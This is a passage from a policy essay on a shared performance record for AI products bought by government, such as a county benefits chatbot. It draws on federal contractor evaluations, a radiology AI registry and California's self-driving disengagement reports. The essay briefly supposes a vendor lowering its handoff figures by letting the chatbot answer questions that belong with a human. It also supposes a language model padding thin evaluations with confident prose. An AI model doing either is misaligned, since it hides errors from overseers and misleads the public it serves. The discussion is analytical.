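| Fix for A | County noticed on 20 April and told the vendor that day; vendor loaded the new limit on 1 May |
| Negative event B | Wrong answers tripled when the model changed on 8 July |
| Fix for B | County noticed on 4 August and told the vendor on 5 August; vendor's new instructions ended the problem on 6 October |
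| Cause | A: vendor did not load the new limit, and accepts this. B: vendor blames the model update; no finding yet |
| Anything else | Vendor gave no notice of the model change |

Over the whole year, 6% of the checked answers were wrong, but the rate was 4% in the first period, 12% in the second and 4% again in the third. The dates also show that the old income limit stayed up for two months mostly because the county took seven weeks to notice it. The vendor corrected it 11 days after hearing about it, but took 62 days to correct the errors that followed the model change. A buyer that can't spare caseworkers to check answers should worry about both faults, since nobody else would have caught them sooner.

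### Whose record a failure enters

Vendor V blames Supplier M for event B, and the figures partly support this. The instructions that had worked with M-4 gave three times as many wrong answers with M-5. But M-5 worked well enough once the vendor rewrote the instructions. The fault lay in the combination of the original instructions and M-5, so there may be no single company that caused it.

The county can't investigate this very far. As Wang and colleagues point out, outsiders who can't change one layer of a system at a time can't tell whether a change in its behaviour comes from a new model, new instructions, another component or some interaction between them. The vendor can learn more by saving a set of questions and running them through the old and new models with the same instructions, provided the supplier still offers the old model. Event B would be much easier to judge if the vendor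 attached the results.

The failure should go on the vendor's record whatever the test finds. The vendor sold the whole product, and buyers want to know whether it works. The vendor also chose the supplier and was in the best position to test M-5 before the public used it. This may seem harsh if the supplier withdrew M-4 at short notice, but the vendor can explain this in the cause field, with evidence, and the next buyer can still see that the chatbot was unreliable for three months.

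The same entry should appear in searches for Supplier M, but as a failure in a product built on its model, not automatically as the supplier's own fault. A supplier whose model is in a thousand products will collect many such entries just because of its size. If several vendors' products got worse in the week that M-5 arrived, the record's operator would have grounds to change the recorded cause. Until then, the cause can be listed as "undetermined", which the form should include as an option. Without it, reporters would have to guess, and most would probably name the company they deal with.

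Government systems can involve even more parties. Two federal agencies list Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app, in their AI inventories. Customs and Border Protection names NEC as the app's vendor. ICE says in its entry that it gets these capabilities through Customs and Border Protection and has no direct contract with NEC. If the app misidentified someone during an ICE operation, ICE would know about the error, but Customs and Border Protection would have the relationship with NEC. An entry in a shared performance record would need to name both agencies, or the report might never reach the people who can demand a fix.

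### The radiology registry

A pooled record of AI deployments already exists in medicine. The American College of Radiology (2024) launched Assess-AI in November 2024 to monitor algorithms that read medical images, such as those that flag brain scans showing bleeding. Hospitals use it to track their algorithms' results over time and compare them with results elsewhere.

The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* explain the method. Software at the hospital collects four kinds of data on each scan: technical details of the image, the algorithm's result, the patient's demographics and the radiologist's report. *What Data is Used* lists the sources, which are systems hospitals already run, such as image archives and electronic health records. The hospital removes identifying details except the scan date and sends the rest to the College. A commercial language model then reads each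 report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found bleeding inside the skull. The registry compares that answer with the algorithm's result and calculates how often the two agree. Each hospital sees its own rate beside a national benchmark and the rates of similar facilities.

Several features of the American College of Radiology's registry would suit a vendor record. The College asks sites to submit data on all eligible patients, though they may exclude international ones, so the registry captures successes as well as failures and counts how often the AI is used. It also collects details of the imaging equipment, protocols and software versions. Health Imaging's *Concerns raised over how hospitals can validate radiology AI algorithms* gives a reason for this. An algorithm may get worse because a hospital changed one of its portable X-ray units, and a registry that tracks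 each unit could help staff find the cause. For the benefits chatbot, the equivalent change would be a new policy manual or a redesigned website.

The College revised its specification seven times in the ten weeks after the first version of July 2024, according to the revision history in Bialecki (2024), *Assess AI Ingest Specification Designed Document v3*. One revision made room for algorithms that produce several results from a scan, and another added information about the reporting physician. The designers of a vendor record should expect to revise their form too, and should number the versions so that a reader knows which questions each reporter answered.

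The registry's main weakness is that it measures agreement with radiologists rather than accuracy. If the radiologist saw the algorithm's result before writing the report, both could make the same mistake and the registry would count it as a success. The language model can also misread reports. Suppose an algorithm agrees with radiologists on 95% of scans, and the language model misreads 3% of reports at random. For a yes-or-no finding, measured agreement would fall to about 92%, and disagreement would look about 50% more common than it was. Hospitals also write reports in very different styles, and one with an unusual style could look worse only because the language model misreads its reports more often. The College calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth" for this reason, and says it tests its prompts and monitors the models' performance.

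A hospital that has not yet bought an algorithm would get little from the registry. Participating sites receive the reports for fees of $1,500 to $12,500, depending on size, plus $500 to register if they are new to the American College of Radiology's registries. The College's *Assess AI Report User Guide* describes a national dashboard containing anonymised data from all facilities. Its FAQs don't give the number of participating sites or describe any public results for named products. AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry* describes comparisons between sites that use AI for identical use cases. These help a hospital judge whether its algorithm is doing unusually badly, but a buyer choosing between two vendors needs separate results for each.

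The registry's method also depends on having an independent answer to compare with the AI's. Radiologists provide one with little extra work because they write a report on every scan anyway, but nobody routinely writes a second answer to a question that the benefits chatbot gets about food assistance. The closest thing is the agency's later decision on the same person's application, and most questions never lead to a decision. For the rest, caseworkers have to check a sample by hand.

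## Getting honest reports filed

Checking a chatbot's answers by hand and writing up the results takes staff time, and most of the benefit goes to other agencies. Suppose an entry about its benefits chatbot would cost a county $600 in staff time. The entry is worth $100 to the county, which will have a better file when the contract comes up for renewal. Thirty other buyers would read it over the next few years, and each would save $100 in testing and mistakes. The entry is worth $3,100 in all, about five times its cost, but the county doesn't write it because it would lose $500 by doing so.

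More readers would not give the county a reason to file. With sixty later buyers, the entry would be worth $6,100, but the county would still lose $500 by filing it. The county will file only if filing costs less, if someone pays or orders it to file, or if it gets more out of the record itself.

The record's operator could raise the county's return by letting only agencies that file read other agencies' entries. A county that expected to use six entries, each worth $100, would then gain $700 by filing and spend $600. But this rule would exclude the forty-first agency, which has no chatbot to report on yet and needs the record more than anyone. The operator could give new buyers access immediately if they agreed to file after their first year.

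An unfavourable entry also takes longer to write. The official has to collect dates and evidence, deal with the vendor's reply and perhaps explain to a supervisor why the county bought the product. Suppose such an entry costs $1,500, and the state offers counties $550 for every entry they file. Counties where the chatbot works well now gain $50 by filing, but counties where it failed would still lose $850. Only the first group files, so the record makes the chatbot look better than it is.

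### What happened when the law required reports

Federal officials are required to file contractor evaluations, but they have often failed to do so. GAO's *Federal Contractors* (2009) estimated that about 23,000 contracts at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Energy and at NASA needed an evaluation in fiscal year 2007. The shared database, then called PPIRS, held about 7,000, or 31%. The Air Force had the best rate, at 47%, and Homeland Security the worst, at 13%. Homeland Security objected that the method understated its rate, but GAO had used the same method for every civilian agency and kept the figure. The real rates may have been lower, because the estimate of required evaluations left out individual orders above the reporting threshold.

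A federal office could well buy the benefits chatbot with one of those orders. In 2007 Homeland Security evaluated about 5% of its orders from GSA's Schedule contracts, and NASA evaluated none. Some officials told GAO they believed GSA was collecting the information, but GSA said the agency placing the order was responsible. Forty agencies buying a chatbot through one shared state contract could easily make the same mistake.

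The database also lacked some of the most useful facts. No government-wide rule required agencies to record in it when they terminated a contract because the contractor defaulted. The Army awarded a $280 million munitions contract to a company that had already lost several contracts this way, and the company defaulted on the new one too. The contracting officer told GAO that the earlier terminations would have affected the decision.

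Several officials said they didn't file evaluations because writing them was not a priority. Fewer than half of the contracting managers GAO spoke to tracked whether their staff had finished them. Managers had no easy way to see which evaluations were due or overdue, or who was responsible for them. Contracting officers often needed information from programme staff, who had watched the contractor work but saw little value in the evaluation.

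Missing reports probably discouraged further reports. Officials choosing a contractor told GAO that they relied on other sources, such as questionnaires and interviews, partly because the database had gaps. If later buyers stop searching a record because it is half empty, an entry is no longer worth $3,100, and the argument for requiring anyone to write one weakens.

### Counting the missing reports

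The government then tried measuring how often agencies filed evaluations. By early 2011, managers in every agency could use a tool in PPIRS to see their filing rate and find the contracts that still needed an evaluation. The Defense Department sent quarterly figures to its senior procurement officials and more than doubled the number of staff it trained each year. According to GAO's *Contractor Performance* (2013), the department's filing rate rose from 56% in October 2011 to 74% in April 2013. The Army's rate rose from 49% to 73%, while the Air Force's fell from 82% to 80%.

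Defense officials gave the tracking tool much of the credit for better oversight. The tool probably helped, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the extra training, which happened at the same time, and Congress's order that the department produce a plan for improvement.

Civilian agencies had the same tool and did much worse. In March 2013 the White House's procurement policy office set targets that required the large agencies to reach 100% compliance by the end of fiscal year 2015. GAO's *Contractor Performance* (2014) found that the government-wide compliance rate rose from 32% to 49% in the year to April 2014, though method changes may explain part of the rise. The Treasury reached 71%, the Interior Department went from 15% to 51%, and GSA reached only 13%. POGO's *Past Performance Compliance Improving But Far From Perfect*, a watchdog group's reading of the same figures, judged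 that eight of the ten largest agencies were still "failing badly".

Filing rates ranged from 13% to 83% under the same tool and rules, so tracking the rate was evidently not enough to make people file. An official at the procurement policy office told GAO that some agencies had put more emphasis on reporting, with managers who watched the figures and met often to discuss them. Other agencies blamed staff shortages and competing work. Some contracting officers still could not get timely feedback from colleagues who had changed jobs or retired.

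The Defense Department kept pushing to raise filing rates. According to a memo reported on by Inside Defense, the rates were 87% for the Air Force, 85% for the Navy and 78% for the Army, against a goal of 95% for fiscal year 2014. But these rates can include forms that are late or nearly empty.

Auditors examined 238 evaluations from 18 offices for the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Audits on Assessing Contractor Performance* (2017). The offices had generally filed the required evaluations, except for 14 Navy contracts and 21 Army contracts. Army officials gave reasons such as losing track of the form or not realising they were still responsible for it. Of the 238 evaluations, 83 were late, by an average of 73 days, and 200 broke the rules on content. In 174, the narrative lacked enough detail to justify the grades. One Air Force official awarded four exceptional grades and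 supported each with a single sentence, and an official at the Defense Logistics Agency awarded two with no supporting text.

Thin evidence can also hurt a vendor. A marginal grade is supposed to be based on harm to the government. An Army official graded a contractor marginal on schedule because 31 of 1,127 pieces of hardware arrived late, then wrote that the delays had no effect on the Army's plans.

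The auditors did not choose their sample statistically, so these proportions may not hold across the department. In 2008 the DoD Office of Inspector General found inadequate narratives in 82% of the evaluations it read, compared with 73% in the later sample, so the quality of the writing improved little, if at all. Over roughly the same period, the share of evaluations that Defense officials finished within the 120-day limit rose from 21% to 74%. The department tracked timeliness, but the filing tool could not measure the quality of the writing.

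Late evaluations would do more damage in a record of AI systems. An evaluation that arrives 73 days after a 120-day deadline describes a period that ended over six months earlier. If the benefits vendor releases a new version every two months, it will have released three more versions by then.

At the time of the audit, CPARS let officials submit a grade with no narrative. The auditors asked for a change requiring some text with every grade, and the board in charge of the system approved it in April 2017. That would stop the blank entries from the Defense Logistics Agency but not the single-sentence ones from the Air Force. The operator of a shared vendor record could instead ask a few randomly chosen counties for the evidence behind a figure. A county that reported 36 wrong answers out of 300 would have to produce all 300 answers.

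The operator also needs to know how many reports there should be. No agency has a list of everyone who uses the chatbot, but the vendor does, because it invoices them. The operator could require that list before including a vendor, then show readers how many customers have reported, for example 31 of 40, so that they know to ask about the other nine.

CPARS was still calculating filing rates for federal agencies in 2024, but the rewritten FAR appears to have dropped the explicit duty to check for missing evaluations every month or quarter. The evidence from 2011 to 2016 suggests this is a mistake, because regular checking seems to have produced more evaluations, though it didn't produce good narratives.

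### What vendors disclose when buyers ask them

The vendor could file the reports instead of an overworked county official. It knows the model version and the settings, and it hears about faults from all forty customers. The GovAI Coalition's FactSheets show how much information vendors volunteer.

Kuehnert and colleagues had two reviewers score each of the 39 completed FactSheets from 1 to 3, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 FactSheets getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

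The form includes a question about current performance levels, but 21 FactSheets contained no results. Eighteen of those mentioned a metric without giving a number. Vendors that gave a number often didn't say what they had tested, as in a claim of 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". None of the results came from a publicly available dataset, so buyers could not repeat the tests or compare products on the same data. Some vendors answered with business benefits, such as how much time the product saved on writing reports.

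The researchers also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Vendors said that anything they wrote to a government might become public under freedom-of-information law and reach their competitors. They considered their prompts and methods of adapting models trade secrets. Those that built on another company's model said they could not disclose its training data or internal workings because they could not see them. Small firms also wanted the publicity, because the coalition posts completed FactSheets in a searchable registry that works as a marketplace.

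These reasons explain why vendors don't disclose training data and methods much better than they explain why vendors don't publish results. A vendor can count how often its own chatbot is wrong without access to its supplier's model, and a rival can't learn how to build the product from its error rate. But a rival could quote that rate in a sales pitch. If one vendor reports that 6% of its chatbot's answers are wrong and its competitors publish nothing, the honest vendor looks worst. A rule that made every vendor report the same measure would remove most of that disadvantage.

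Vendors were sometimes more candid in private. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the city not to use the answer against it. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a vendor may tell a customer things it would not put in a public registry.

Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products on the basis of FactSheets alone. One alternative they suggest is helping governments share their past experiences as purchasers. They did not test this idea, but it is close to a shared vendor record. The coalition already has more than 600 public-sector members who could contribute, though each would still face the same $500 loss as the county.

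### California's disengagement reports

One possible remedy for both the missing results and the vague answers is a legal duty to report a number, which California tried with self-driving cars. Companies testing on its public roads had to report their miles driven and number of "disengagements" to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) each year. A disengagement meant that the car left autonomous mode, either because its technology had failed or because the test driver had to take over immediately for safety.

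The definition left companies a lot of room to decide what to report. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper on sharing data from self-driving cars, notes that the rule did not define "immediate" control or "safe operation". Suppose a car drifts towards a parked van and the test driver grabs the wheel. One company might report it, while another might rerun the scene in a simulator, decide that the car would have missed the van, and leave it out. Both could argue that they had followed the rule. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) concludes that the reporting requirement was too imprecise to produce uniform or complete reports.

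Even honest counts were hard to interpret. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the best rate of 2019 as 76 disengagements per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles. But companies did not have to record what types of road they had used, and they could change the point at which a car gave up control. If one sensor failed and another compensated, the failure might never appear in the count. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) argues that readers often cannot compare systems without knowing where and when the cars drove. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), the state never designed the reports for ranking companies.

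A company could therefore improve its figure without improving its car. It could test on quieter roads, or tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. The benefits vendor would be similarly tempted if it had to report how often its chatbot passed a question to a human. The easiest way to lower that number is to have the chatbot answer questions that a human should handle.

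The reports also stopped at the point when most customers become interested. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, companies did not have to report disengagements for vehicles operating under deployment permits, which they need before offering a service to the public. Under the same rule, a record of AI vendors would cover the county's trial of the chatbot but end when the county started using it.

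According to a California State Assembly hearing paper (2026), the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with more precise measures and updated its rules on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists the new focus as system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, along with wider reporting of collisions and data on miles travelled. These are better choices because a sensor can record hard braking whatever the company thinks of the incident, and other drivers tend to notice a car stuck in the road. However, the companies still file the reports, and the rules are too new to show whether the figures will be comparable.

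### Logs, outside assessors and a division of labour

Automatic logs have the same advantage for a chatbot. They can record the number of questions and refusals, the hours of downtime, and the model's identifier for each answer, with English and Spanish kept separate. Once they are set up, each further report takes almost no work and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But logs don't show whether an answer is wrong. The 310 or so answers that quoted the old income limit would have looked normal in them. The vendor also usually keeps the logs, so the county should insist on receiving its own unsummarised copy as the chatbot runs.

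An independent assessor can recognise wrong answers and has no product to sell or purchase to defend, but the drawback is the price. If an assessor charges $2,000 to check 300 answers at one agency, checking all forty agencies in the pool would cost $80,000 a year. Checking eight chosen at random would cost $16,000, or $400 for each agency in the pool, and no agency would know in advance whether it would be checked. The operator should choose and pay the assessor, because an assessor who depends on the vendor for work has a reason to please the vendor.

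That leaves the buyer, the only party that sees how the system affected its own telephone queue and caseload. Buyers are not neutral either. More than half of the contracting managers GAO met in 2009 said officials struggle to separate a contractor's failures from the government's own, such as vague or changing requirements. A county that forgot to upload its new policy manual may honestly believe the chatbot is at fault. Officials may also soften a grade, or say nothing, for fear of a dispute with the vendor.

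It therefore makes sense to divide the entry among them, giving each part to whoever knows most about it and can least easily distort it.

| Part of the entry | Who supplies it | How someone else can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked, refusals, downtime | Automatic logs, copied to the buyer | Compare the buyer's copy with the vendor's totals |
| Model version, settings, safeguards | Vendor | Compare with identifiers in the logs and with other customers' entries |
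| Wrong answers | Buyer, from a random sample | Assessor rechecks the sample at a few agencies |
| Negative events and dates of fixes | Buyer | Compare with support tickets and the vendor's reply |
| Cause of a failure | Buyer and vendor, separately | Assessor examines serious disagreements |

This still leaves the county with the most expensive job, which is checking answers.

### Making reports cheaper or harder to avoid

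An agency can require officials to report every instance of some events. In July 2008 the Defense Department told contracting officers to report every termination for default or cause within ten days, whatever the contract was worth. By early January 2009 the list had 19 entries, the smallest worth about $14,000 and the largest over $88 million. GAO did not count the terminations in those months, so the 19 entries could be all of them or a small part. A government-wide rule followed in 2010. The Department of State's *Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System (CPARS)* rule also requires officials to enter every termination, regardless of value. Such a requirement works well for terminations because they leave dated paperwork that an auditor can compare with the list.

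However, a termination comes late, and a county that dislikes a cheap chatbot will probably let the subscription lapse instead. A record for AI needs earlier triggers for reports. The software could open a partly completed form when the model's identifier changes, when the service is down for more than four hours, or when an agency switches off a language or does not renew. In the sample entry, the model changed on 8 July and the county noticed the extra errors on 4 August. A form sent on 8 July with instructions to recheck fifty answers might have saved most of those four weeks.

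A state that helps counties pay for their chatbots could close the gap by withholding the last $600 of each grant until the county files its entry. That $600 would buy $3,000 of benefit for other agencies. But the inspector general's findings show what can go wrong when an agency rewards filing alone, so the state should release the money only after someone has checked that evidence supports the figures. It should also pay for the extra hours it takes to document a failure, because a fixed payment per form would favour positive reports that are easy to write.

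Withholding a vendor's payment until the county files its report would be a bad idea. The vendor would lose out because of the county's delay, and would press the county for a quick, favorable report.

Procurement experts told Federal News Network, which covers federal agencies, that CPARS evaluations take too long to complete. Contractor self-assessments are meant to reduce that work. In *Contractor Self-Assessments*, Koses (2021) told GSA's contracting officers that they could ask a vendor to assess its own performance under the same headings as the official form, but could not require it to. Officers were also free to ignore the vendor's assessment. In the suggested timetable, the officer sends the request 60 days before the 120-day limit starts to run, and the vendor replies within a month. Koses argued that editing someone else's draft is much faster than starting from nothing, and that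 a vendor that tracks its own performance may have fewer problems.

A former federal executive described the memo as a permission slip, according to Federal News Network's *GSA, DHS making big push to address shortcomings in contractor assessments*. Few people seem to have used that permission. In September 2024, Michael Derrios, the State Department's senior procurement executive, told Federal News Network that "little to none" of the department's evaluations included a self-assessment, though he wanted more. In the same discussion, Soraya Correa, former chief procurement officer at Homeland Security, said that contractors hesitate to admit problems. She thought this was counterproductive because she distrusted any vendor that claimed never to have made a mistake.

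Contractors blame the agencies. In a GovConRx survey reported by Federal News Network, almost 75% of respondents said their government customers had resisted self-assessments. GovConRx promotes self-assessments, so its survey is not neutral evidence. Both complaints could be true, since a vendor has little reason to write a candid draft for an official who does not want one.

Suppose the benefits vendor supplied a draft that cut the county's cost of filing from $600 to $200. The county would still lose $100 by filing, so it wouldn't file voluntarily unless the cost fell below $100. The saving would, however, make a legal duty to file easier to obey and a payment for filing cheaper to fund. A draft could also make the report less complete. If the vendor leaves out the two months of wrong income limits, a busy official who is only editing may leave them out too. The county should therefore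 list the negative events itself before it opens the vendor's draft.

Software could do some of the drafting instead. The procurement policy office and Homeland Security ran a pilot that used AI to collect data for the ratings. An executive at GovConRx told Federal News Network that the pilot had trouble with data quality, which is unsurprising if most narratives in the system resemble the ones the inspector general read. A language model could turn those single-sentence narratives into confident-sounding paragraphs without adding evidence, which would make weak evaluations harder for an auditor to spot.

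Software is more useful for the parts of the entry that are already recorded elsewhere. It can copy the number of questions from the logs, the version dates from the vendor's notices and the repair dates from support tickets, with a link to each source. It can also block an error rate from being entered until the county attaches the answers its staff checked. County staff still have to read those answers and decide which ones were wrong.

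## Keeping ratings informative

Even if every agency that uses a benefits chatbot files its evaluation on time, the grades could still be useless to the next agency considering it. Officials might give higher grades each year although vendors perform no better (rating inflation), or give nearly every vendor the same grade (rating compression).

Inflation and compression often occur together, but compression does more harm. If every official raised every grade by one step, and no vendor had already been at the top, the vendors would stay in the same order, and a buyer who knew about the increase could subtract a step. If every official wrote "satisfactory" on every form, the average grade might even fall, but a buyer could not adjust the grades to find out which vendors were better. Inflation turns into compression once so many vendors reach the top grade that it no longer distinguishes them.

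### What the federal grades show

US officials rarely give contractors low grades. Black, Henley and Clute (2014), in *Determining the Value of Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System (CPARS) Narratives*, examined 715 evaluations of Army service contracts from five contracting offices. The contractor got a marginal or unsatisfactory grade on at least one factor in only 22 of them (3.08%).

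A low failure rate doesn't prove that the grades are too high. A grade of Satisfactory means only that the contractor met the contract's requirements, and perhaps most contractors do. Proving inflation would require comparing the grades with a separate measure of performance.

The inspector general of USAID, then the US foreign aid agency, made such a comparison in 2019 (quoted in Igoe, 2021, *USAID enlists artificial intelligence to fix contractor evaluations*). No contract in the sample was rated below satisfactory, and the average rating was 4 out of 5, or very good. The two contracts with the worst results had achieved 27% and 10% of what USAID expected, yet their average ratings were 5, or exceptional, and 4.5. Poor results need not mean poor work, because an aid project can fail for reasons outside the contractor's control, such as a war. But an exceptional rating is hard to justify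 for a project that achieved so little of what was expected.

That audit found ratings that looked too high at one agency, but it could not show whether they had been rising. More widely, ratings seem to have fallen. According to data from the consulting group GovConRx, cited by Igoe, officials had given more "satisfactory" grades since 2014 and fewer of the two grades above it. Igoe does not report the size of the change.

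Stephanie Kostro of the Professional Services Council, a trade group for government contractors, told Igoe that the trends pointed to how officials grade, not to worse work by contractors. Any grade other than satisfactory needs much more justification and exposes the agency to a challenge, so a busy official has good reason to choose the middle of the scale. Kostro is not neutral, since her members would like higher grades. Her account does fit the rules, though. The written definitions, which demand more evidence for the top two grades, entered the FAR in 2013, just before the trend began, but nobody seems to have tested whether they caused it.

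One USAID contractor complained to Igoe's outlet, Devex, that evaluators praised its work in their comments but rated it only satisfactory. The company guessed that officials were trying to combat grade inflation. If so, the lower rating was still uninformative, because it didn't match the evaluators' comments.

The federal evidence for compression is therefore fairly good. The evidence for inflation is weaker because, although some grades look far too high, nobody has shown that grades have risen generally.

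### Why officials avoid low grades

For *The Efficacy of the Government's Use of Past Performance Information*, Hawkins (2014) interviewed eight people in one US military service who evaluate contractors, most of them programme managers. All seven who discussed accuracy said that evaluations are too often inaccurate. Hawkins found the interviewees through personal contacts, so they may not be typical.

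He writes that "the degree of inflation is unknown", and eight interviews could not measure it. He also suggests that the distortion must be large because officials rarely use past performance to choose between proposals. That doesn't follow, since officials would also ignore accurate grades if they were nearly identical or described a different kind of work.

The interviews are more useful on the reasons for high grades. Some evaluators feared a dispute with the contractor, but several other reasons had nothing to do with pressure. Some evaluators thought it unfair to grade a contractor below satisfactory for one failure when it had done much else well. Some worried that a low grade would shut the company out of future federal work. One said many ratings could have been a lot lower if the government had supported the contractor properly and communicated with it. Another could not mark down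 a disappointing contractor because the contract set no standard for the work.

Staff changes also affected the grades. One interviewee had to evaluate a contractor soon after taking over a programme. He had never worked with the company and barely knew what an evaluation was, so he in effect let the company write its own.

Low grades can be wrong too. According to Hawkins, some evaluators threatened contractors with a bad rating during the work, or gave one afterwards as revenge. The threats were most common where the government was locked in to a supplier and had little other leverage. A county that can't easily replace its chatbot might be tempted to use ratings against its vendor in the same way.

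Many of these officials were trying to be fair. They had to give a single grade for a year of mixed performance, while considering their own agency's mistakes and the rating's effect on the company's future. A grade of "satisfactory" would do the least damage if they were wrong.

### What the narratives add

When most vendors have the same grade, a buyer could still learn from the written narratives which ones did better. Black and colleagues tested this by reading the narratives in all 715 Army evaluations. The three of them first scored the same 30 evaluations to check that they agreed, then divided up the rest.

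They judged that 38.6% of the narratives added a very good or exceptional amount of useful information to the grades, about 28% added a satisfactory amount, and about a third added little or nothing. Officials had sometimes pasted the same or nearly the same text into several evaluations. One contracting professional they interviewed had seen a narrative reused year after year with the wrong dates still in it.

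About 8.3% of the narratives contradicted at least one of the grades. Such a contradiction is sometimes a sign of inflation, as when an official describes mediocre work and grades it very good. But Black and colleagues did not report how often the text was worse than the grade rather than better, so the figure can't measure inflation. The figure is also approximate, because the three readers treated scores one point apart as a match in their test of agreement, and one point could separate a contradiction from a satisfactory explanation.

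The contracting staff interviewed tended to trust the narrative over the grade when the two conflicted. One had seen officials rate cost control "excellent" on a fixed-price contract, where the government pays the same amount however well the contractor controls its costs.

The 22 evaluations with a low grade had much better narratives. All 22 used objective data, compared with about 77% of the others, and 91% were comprehensive, compared with 62%. An interviewee explained that a contractor will just agree to a good grade, whereas an official who gives a bad one expects the contractor to read every word and wants to explain the decision.

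The forty-first agency would therefore learn most about the few vendors it would probably reject anyway. It most needs detail when comparing vendors that all passed, but the narratives for those vendors would be the least detailed.

### What a passing grade is worth

When nearly every vendor passes, a buyer learns little from a pass. Suppose 20% of 1,000 vendors are poor, and officials pass 90% of the poor vendors and 98% of the good ones. Of the 964 vendors that pass, 180 are poor, so a pass lowers the chance that a vendor is poor only from 20% to about 19%.

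| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor vendors | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Good vendors | 784 | 16 | 800 |
| All vendors | 964 | 36 | 1,000 |
| Share that are poor | 19% | 56% | 20% |

In an invented example, a buyer who hasn't seen a vendor's grade puts the chance that the vendor is poor at 20%. A pass lowers that chance only to about 19%. A fail raises it to about 56%, but only 36 vendors in 1,000 fail. That 3.6% failure rate is close to the 3.08% among the Army contracts, so a rate that low is compatible with a market in which one vendor in five is poor.

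Collecting more grades of this kind would not help much. If five agencies graded a vendor independently and all five passed it, the chance that it is poor would fall to 14%. In practice it would fall by less, since officials at all five agencies have the same reasons to avoid a low grade.

Failing more of the poor vendors would help more. If officials failed half of them and treated the good ones as before, a pass would lower the chance that a vendor is poor to 11%, and a fail would raise it to 86%. A designer who wants informative ratings should therefore concentrate on making deserved low grades easier to give.

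A buyer can also learn from which agencies file nothing. Suppose 10 of the chatbot's 40 customers are unhappy with it. Happy customers file an evaluation 80% of the time and unhappy ones 40% of the time, and everyone who files gives a pass. The record then contains 28 passes and no fails. Of the 12 customers that filed nothing, six (50%) are unhappy, compared with 25% of all customers.

If 28 of a vendor's 40 customers submit evaluations and all 28 are passes, an operator that has the vendor's customer list should show passes as a share of all customers (28 of 40) as well as a share of evaluations (28 of 28). A rival with 40 customers and 38 evaluations, all passes, would look better on the first measure and the same on the second. Some agencies don't submit evaluations only because they are short of staff, so missing evaluations don't prove that the product is bad.

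### Agreeing the standard in advance

To reduce compression, Kostro proposes that agencies and contractors settle early what would count as very good or exceptional performance, so that the official already has a justification when entering the grade. This would suit an AI system whose results staff can measure. The contract for the benefits chatbot could define fewer than 3% wrong answers as very good, 3% to 6% as satisfactory and more than 6% as marginal.

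Under this contract, the county in the sample entry would have graded its vendor satisfactory at first, marginal after the model change tripled the errors, and satisfactory again after the repair. The official would not have to decide whether a marginal grade was fair to the vendor, and the checked answers would supply the evidence.

The bands should be wide, because samples vary by chance. With 300 checked answers, an observed error rate of 4% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. A chatbot that is really wrong 5% of the time could easily land in the marginal band. Readers should see the number of answers checked and the number wrong next to the grade, so they don't make too much of small differences.

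A quota, such as allowing officials to rate only a fifth of vendors exceptional, would also spread the grades. But an agency with one chatbot has nothing to rank it against, and a quota would force officials to grade vendors differently even when they performed equally well.

### The proposal to record only failures

A more drastic remedy is to stop grading altogether, as both chambers of Congress proposed for defence contracts in their 2025 drafts of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law on defence policy. Representative Elise Stefanik introduced the House version, which called for an "objective, fact-based, and simplified system" covering only measurable negative events, according to HSToday's *House, Senate Seek to Overhaul How DoD Evaluates Contractors*.

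The legal blog post SmallGovCon's *2026 NDAA* sets out the details of the two drafts, which were nearly identical. Contracting officers would no longer report positive or neutral assessments. They would have to report these events:

- delivery of defective products;
- late deliveries;
- improper markings on technical data, or improper claims of rights over it;
- defective pricing;
- failure to pass required contract clauses on to subcontractors;
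- false claims or misrepresentations;
- breaches of safety or regulatory requirements;
- significant cybersecurity breaches or failures.

The Secretary of Defense could add other indicators if they used verifiable data and the department published them in its procurement rules. Software would calculate a score from the events that officers entered and scale it by the number and value of the company's contracts. The system would start 180 days after the bill became law. The department would report to Congress a year later, and GAO would review the system within three years.

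The case for this plan is strong in some respects. Two officials are more likely to agree that a delivery was late than that a contractor was "very good". An officer with nothing bad to report would have almost nothing to write. The evaluators who told Hawkins that it was unfair to condemn a year's work for one failure could record the failure without grading the year. Officials also already document failures better than successes, as the Army narratives show.

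However, officers would still have to judge whether a cybersecurity breach was "significant" or a product "defective". Every entry would count against the contractor, so an officer who now writes "satisfactory" to avoid an argument could avoid one by entering nothing, and automatic scoring can't correct for a missing entry. If officers entered an event for only 10% of poor vendors and 2% of good ones, a buyer would learn exactly as much from a clean record as from the passing grade in the table above.

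A blank record would also be hard to interpret. It could belong to an excellent contractor, a mediocre one that never broke a rule, or one whose customer wasn't paying attention. A contractor couldn't improve its record by doing more than the contract required. That could matter, since four of the six people who discussed motivation with Hawkins thought evaluations encourage contractors to perform better.

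A list of events also would not distinguish serious failures from trivial ones unless officers recorded the harm. For example, the few pieces of Army hardware that arrived late without affecting anyone's plans would presumably have counted as late deliveries. Scaling would make the number look small, but readers still would not know that the delay did no damage.

SmallGovCon raised the practical objection that civilian agencies would have kept using grades. A contractor that worked for both sides of government would then have had two kinds of record, and officials on each side would have had to interpret the other's.

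### Whether it became law

The proposal to make the Defense Department replace its grades very probably did not survive the negotiations between the two chambers. President Trump signed the final Act on 18 December 2025. Commentators often say, mistakenly, that Congress ordered the replacement. Hayes, for example, wrote that the Act "mandates a fundamental overhaul" of how the department records contractor performance.

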